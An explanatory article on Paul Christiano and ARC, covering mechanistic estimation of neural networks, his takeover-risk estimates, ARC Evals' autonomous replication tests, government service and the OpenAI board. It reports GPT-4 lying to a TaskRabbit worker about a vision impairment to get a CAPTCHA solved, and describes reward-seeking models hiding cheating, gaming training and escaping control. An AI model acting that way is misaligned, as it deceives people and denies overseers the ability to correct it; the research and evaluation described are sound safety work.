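The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights, which every network has before training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. Christiano was a joint senior author. The method, cumulant propagation, comes from the 2022 paper. It describes each layer's activity by its means, variances, covariances and higher-order statistics called cumulants, then uses these and the weights to calculate the same statistics for the next layer.

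In a very small example, two neurons receive independent standard normal inputs. Each outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. A third neuron of the same kind takes as its input the first output minus half the second, which has mean 0.199 and variance 0.426. If that input followed a bell curve, the third neuron's mean output would be 0.372. The true value is 0.323, because the input's distribution is lopsided. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure such departures from the bell curve. In a wide network each neuron adds up hundreds of outputs, so the departures are smaller and a few orders of cumulants are enough.

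Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of width n and fixed depth, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of n at the same accuracy, provided the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the standard kind described above. With 256 neurons per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

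The results on rare events matter more for safety. With enough computing for 5,695 samples, sampling gives almost no information about an event with a probability of one in 500,000. The mechanistic method estimated probabilities of about that size with a relative error below 30 percent. Training on such estimates could teach a model to avoid a disaster it had never encountered in training. The team tried this kind of training on a tiny scale, fitting a network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

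ARC also worked on random products, which give the probability that many random conditions all hold. One example is a logical formula with 20 clauses, each ruling out one of the eight settings of three variables. If the clauses were independent, a fraction (7/8)²⁰ of all assignments, or 6.9 percent, would satisfy the formula, but clauses that share variables are correlated. ARC's algorithms multiply in one clause at a time and simplify the result after each step, keeping the information most likely to matter later. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026), the algorithms roughly match or beat sampling for such formulas and for a similar problem in geometry. They do less well on the permanent, a sum over all the ways of matching a matrix's rows to its columns.

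ARC and the contest company AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026 to get outside help with deeper networks. Entrants receive the weights of a random network and must estimate its average outputs within a limit on computation. They may use any method, but ARC predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

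Phase 1 offered $50,000 in prizes and used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, with a compute budget equal to about 65,000 runs of each network. The organisers reported in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), describes a cumulant method that had 77 percent less error than ARC's version but still nearly eight times the error of a sampling method with carefully spaced inputs.

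For Phase 2, with another $100,000, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, to make cumulant methods more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method grows at most in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the depth, n the width and K the highest order of cumulant it tracks. The change makes L/n eight times smaller, so the conjectured bound for K = 3 falls by a factor of 512, while the budget still allows about 65,000 runs. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. At least one cumulant entry did fairly well. 504aldo published a third-order method in *Everything we tried* while in about tenth place.

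Phase 1 shows that ARC lacks a competitive method for deep networks, even when the weights are random. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good enough mechanistic method exists. The principle is hard to refute because ARC can attribute any failure to structure that nobody has pointed out yet.

Trained networks are even harder to explain, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important and the present method would ignore them. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training, and the researchers expect it to be much more difficult. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account from 2026, says that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example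 of turning structure into a usable explanation. It also says that nobody had made mechanistic anomaly detection, which connects this work to the vault problem, into a well-defined conjecture, and that it was mostly on hold. The researcher thought the most neglected question was what the system should be aligned to.

### Why Christiano went back

Christiano explained his return as executive director in *Returning to ARC*. He argues that developers correct bad behaviour by training a model in situations they build to penalise it. Both a model that behaves as intended and one that seeks reward and has learned to avoid penalties will do well in this training. This is the problem of the two reporters on a larger scale. If developers caught a reward-seeking model cheating, they would regain control and retrain it, so the model would have an incentive to stop them from noticing or from regaining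 control. A powerful enough model, deployed widely enough, could probably do so permanently.

Christiano does not claim that training must produce models of this kind, and he thinks some of the alternatives are worse. Current systems focus on the task at hand and would take over only if that helped with the task. A model with ambitious long-term goals might look better aligned, because it would behave well in every evaluation to get deployed. If training drifted towards such a model, its good behaviour would earn reward, and more training might make it more capable without changing its goals. Christiano sees no interesting conceptual step between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get reward and one that would try to take over the US government.

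Christiano guesses there is a 20–30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Most current research aims to influence how models generalise from their training, to prevent harmful actions, or to detect misalignment. Attempts to influence generalisation could all fail together if very capable models game their training however developers set it up. Detecting misalignment doesn't show developers how to fix it. Developers could slow down, but he thinks even dramatic evidence of danger would probably not lead to a delay of four years. People would spend much of any delay on emergencies, and the AI helping them might produce strategic and conceptual work that only looks good. He therefore wants researchers to do some of the thinking for a new approach now.

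ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so a search like the one that trains a network could also explain it. He thinks this is less likely than not. His main evidence is that mathematicians have reliably explained the patterns they found by hand. Proofs have sometimes taken centuries, but ARC needs only heuristic explanations, which have often come much sooner. For example, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published the formula for pairs of primes in 1923, though they could not prove that there are infinitely many pairs. It is a guess that the same holds for patterns found by training trillions of parameters.

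Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically, handle real-world data, and answer questions about behaviour that sampling cannot answer. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of AI takeover by a couple of percent of its current level, for instance from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out in 6 to 12 months, which means between February and August 2027.

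### Objections

One commenter found the 20–30 percent figure confusing because Christiano had written that today's models are not aligned with human intent. To the commenter, this meant that existing methods had already failed and could hardly "scale" to anything better. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He thought that existing systems wouldn't take over and that developers could push existing methods much harder. He acknowledged that one of the main arguments against working at ARC is that existing methods may be good enough in principle, in which case the danger is that developers apply them badly.

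The commenter objected that most of what developers call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at similar rates in all models despite very different investments in alignment. Christiano answered that he counted such training among existing techniques and thought it more likely to help than the commenter did, but did not think the point worth arguing there. His definition resolves the apparent contradiction but is not evidence that the methods will keep working, and his 70–80 percent estimate for them is as much a guess as his other estimates.

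Another commenter doubted that alignment can be found in a model's computation at all. Whether an employee has served a manager's intent depends on the purpose of the request, what the manager got wrong, the effects on other people and whether the employee had a chance to ask. A complete account of the employee's brain would not be enough to answer that question. Similarly, an explanation of a network might predict everything it does without showing which actions are manipulation and which are justified departures from instructions.

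Christiano came closest to answering this in a reply to a different comment. ARC is starting with computations, where the question has an exact meaning, and will then turn to things people can observe. For things that nobody can define precisely, he hopes to identify them as the causes of what people observe, so that "the diamond" would mean whatever normally produces the pictures of a diamond. He called this "far from a complete story".

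Asked about a chess program, Christiano said an explanation would give a lower probability of winning in games where the program was not trying to win, but would never show directly that it was not trying. For a model that might attempt a takeover, developers could estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should jump when the attempt begins. That would be enough for many purposes without a definition of manipulation, but Christiano pointed out that it would miss a takeover that no investigation could uncover.

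Such estimates are a long way off. ARC has a collection of very small trained networks called AlgZoo, including one with 432 parameters. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

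## Testing frontier models, government service and the OpenAI board

### ARC Evals and METR

While ARC's theorists looked for explanations of neural networks, the nonprofit's ARC Evals team tested what the strongest models could already do. Beth Barnes ran the team, and Christiano and the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky advised it. It worked largely apart from the rest of ARC.

ARC Evals focused on autonomous replication, a model's ability to keep itself running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. If a model cannot do this, its developer has a simple argument that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and outsiders can check that argument by experiment. Otherwise, the developer needs a different argument, such as that the model is demonstrably aligned.

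In a typical test, a program repeatedly prompted the model for its next action, carried it out and returned the result. The model could run code on a remote server, control a browser and write out its reasoning. Researchers reviewed each action before it was carried out and simulated any that might do harm. If the model tried to email someone, the message went to a researcher, who replied in the recipient's place. When the model got stuck, the team made small changes to its instructions to see whether it could succeed.

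OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. ARC tested whether the model, given a little money and an account for running language models, could make more money, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists tasks that include a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up an open-source language model on a new server. In one test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to ask for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model, which had instructions to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

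GPT-4 could lie to a person to get a task done, but ARC found it ineffective at replicating itself. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for these tasks. It also did not have access to the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the released version before anyone could judge it reliably.

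Christiano co-authored the team's fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The researchers built four simple agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks relevant to replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and were far from able to replicate. However, the results depended heavily on the prompts and the software around the model, and a better-built agent might have done more with the same model. The researchers also knew of no evidence that scores on such tests rise smoothly as models grow, so a failure in 2023 was a poor guide to how the next generation would perform.

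ARC Evals also supported responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to stronger protections as its models become more capable. In December 2023 the team became a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It has since tested many OpenAI and Anthropic models. In August 2026 METR published the first independent audit findings on OpenAI's hacking of Hugging Face, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

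In September 2023 the British government appointed Christiano to the advisory board of its Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the UK AI Safety Institute. That year he also became one of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that this legal form does not make them accountable to the public. The company therefore gave the trustees, who have no financial stake in it, the power to choose some of its directors. Christiano left the Trust in April 2024 to take a government job, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on LessWrong.

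### The US AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST in November 2023. In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was public, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign over it. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources, one of whom alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process. Staff feared for the institute's objectivity because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives priority to the long-term future. Critics of the movement think its concern with future catastrophes distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation.

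Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the work that President Biden's executive order had given the institute, including on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He also sympathised with the scientists, saying that NIST had always done well-grounded measurement and that tests for hypothetical risks were uncharted territory. He hoped that the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, would reconsider the appointment if it would make leading scientists quit.

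Raimondo went ahead with the appointment in April, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano head of AI safety. His duties, which NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) lists in the same words, were to design and conduct tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security. He was also to contribute guidance on such tests and on ways to reduce the risks. The work was close to what ARC Evals had done, but the government could draw on classified knowledge about weapons that a nonprofit lacks.

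In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. It and its British counterpart then published the results of two sets of pre-deployment tests. In November they reported on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got around its built-in safeguards in most cases with publicly known tricks. In December the institutes reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 18 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best comparison model had solved 14. Testing was Christiano's area, but the results were the joint work of the two institutes. The American institute also issued draft guidance for developers on evaluating and reducing risks, but it had no power to stop a release.

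In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that layoffs planned at NIST under President Trump could end the institute, because most of its staff were still on probation. NIST records that in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, the national-security work that Christiano had joined to do. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to oppose foreign rules that he considered burdensome for American companies.

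Christiano stayed through the change of administration. By August 2026, when he went back to ARC, he was working at CAISI one day a week, according to a footnote in *Returning to ARC*.

### The OpenAI Foundation board

The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that Christiano was joining its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. The Foundation controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the committee oversees safety and security practices at both. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, which overstates his position at the company.

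Christiano remained a senior technical adviser at CAISI. According to a footnote to the announcement, he will recuse himself in that role from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal from evaluations prevents him from testing the models of OpenAI's competitors while he helps govern OpenAI. It also means he has given up the work the government hired him to do in 2024.

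Financial News reported suspicions that AI companies were recruiting officials to influence regulation, though it noted that the appointment could also strengthen safety. In July, OpenAI had hired Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan. In February, Anthropic had made Chris Liddell, a former deputy White House chief of staff, a director. Christiano's recusal covers his own decisions in government but doesn't address the broader worry that officials may go easier on companies that might later offer them a position.

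In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce this risk significantly if it acted well. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge all developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

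He gave two reasons for thinking the danger was close. The first was that AI might soon do AI research by itself. OpenAI had predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take several months to several years. Better algorithms would then produce more and better automated researchers, which would improve the algorithms further. He thought this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. In that case, algorithms could improve more in six months than they had since the transformer was invented in 2017, and the result would be superintelligence, AI much better than people at almost everything.

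The second reason, which also led him to return to ARC, is that AI agents trained to get as much reward as they can may learn to escape human control. He wrote that recent incidents had shown this risk to be more than theoretical. He believes only national and international coordination can reduce it to an acceptable level. In the meantime, each developer can improve its safeguards, slow down where necessary and publish its evidence about risk.

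### Estimates of takeover and doom

Christiano has given estimates of the risks from AI for years, and people have often misread them because they refer to different events. In a 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast, he gave a 10–20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. He also put the chance of "doom" shortly after human-level AI arrives at "50/50".

His April 2023 post *My views on "doom"* explained how both could be true. He gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. An AI takeover accounted for 22 percentage points of this, with 15 for systems that people build and 7 for smarter systems that those systems go on to build. Just over half of the total came from other outcomes, with 9 points for most people dying in some other way and 15 for other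 lasting failures, such as a permanent dystopia. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lays out the numbers as charts.

One commenter on the post thought disaster was at least 95 percent likely if governments and companies failed to respond effectively. Christiano put the chance of takeover by systems that people build at about 50 percent, even if nobody tried to prevent it. He was skeptical of confidence in either direction because he thought nobody knew how hard the problem would be.

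In 2026 he began to give dates. The September figures in the table come from his statement on joining the OpenAI board, and the November figures come from his podcast interview with Patel, in which he spoke as a private citizen.

| Date | Event | Horizon | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Bankless podcast | AI takeover with many or most people dead | None given | 10–20% |
| 2023, Bankless podcast | "Doom" | Shortly after human-level AI | "50/50" |
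| April 2023 | AI takeover | None given | 22% |
| April 2023 | Most people die, from any cause | Ten years after powerful AI | 20% |
| April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Ten years after powerful AI | 46% |
| August 2026 | AI takeover | None given | Similar to 20–30% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
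| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence, if development does not slow | One year | About 1 in 3 |

His overall estimate of the probability of takeover hardly changed between 2023 and August 2026, but the timing was new. If the total was still 20–30 percent in September, the 15 percent for the next three years was at least half of it.

It is less clear how much Christiano's estimate rose between September and November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gave a single number, but Christiano had said only that the risk looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. Proportionally, 4 percent is also closer to 10 than to 1. He added that the risk would be significantly more than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. If the chance of superintelligence is one in three and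 a takeover within the year would require it, that implies that superintelligence would lead to a takeover more than 30 percent of the time.

Christiano warns against treating these figures as very precise. In September he said they expressed his subjective beliefs and roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he had no model that produces stable estimates. In 2023 he told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33 percent one day and 66 the next. By that standard, a move from 4 to 10 percent in two months could be noise.

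However, he pointed to new evidence in November, when he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The talks covered alignment, the oversight of self-improving AI, and governance, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. In the second, he said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years and a material risk within six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). AI had produced a surge of mathematical results in October that he thought surpassed the previous decade, and he asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way.

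Christiano acknowledged that machine learning research is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power for its experiments. But he argued that it also attracts much more money and attention, because automating it is a major goal of the leading companies. The comparison with mathematics is suggestive but imperfect, because a computer can check a proof, while a new training method has to be tested in experiments that may be slow and expensive. His forecast for automated research, from several months to several years, is wide enough to allow for that difference.

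### The case for a pause

In the November interview, Christiano argued that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, because any improvement made before then could also be stolen. He meant the algorithms for both pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and reinforcement learning. He worries that a company may someday need to slow down because its models are becoming dangerous, but will feel unable to if a foreign rival such as China can steal its models or methods and continue from the same point.

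Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin, the intruders reached the messaging service Slack or OpenAI's shared code, with enough access to extract most of the companies' algorithmic work. Christiano estimated that fixing security would take at least several months and possibly six to 12. ARC Evals had already suggested in 2023 that developers should protect sufficiently capable models against theft, but the proposal to stop research until they do so goes considerably further.

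The pause would also allow more time for alignment work. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better grading of models' work and fixes for known ways of cheating to help with the next few rounds of models, but he gives none of today's methods more than a 50 percent chance of keeping superintelligence under human control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves while they are rapidly improving, and it would be bad if no one could risk slowing down at that point.

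Christiano admitted that few people share his view. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, had argued the opposite in a 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She was writing about a pause imposed by governments, but two of her objections also apply here. One is that a pause makes later progress more abrupt. Companies would keep buying chips while algorithm research stood still, and capabilities could jump when research resumed. Christiano had used a similar argument to defend his work on RLHF. Limiting the pause to a year or less would make the jump smaller, but the jump would still come at a time when he considers sudden progress especially dangerous.

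Belrose's other objection is that research would move to countries with looser rules. Christiano's point about theft partly answers this, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. But a rival with the stolen algorithms would still need enough chips to train and run the models, so an American company might keep much of its advantage even with poor security. If so, it would lose more by pausing than Christiano's argument suggests.

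He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but did not say whether anyone at either company supported one. Such an agreement would not bind Google or the Chinese developers, and either company could gain by breaking it, a risk of such agreements that Christiano had warned about in 2016.
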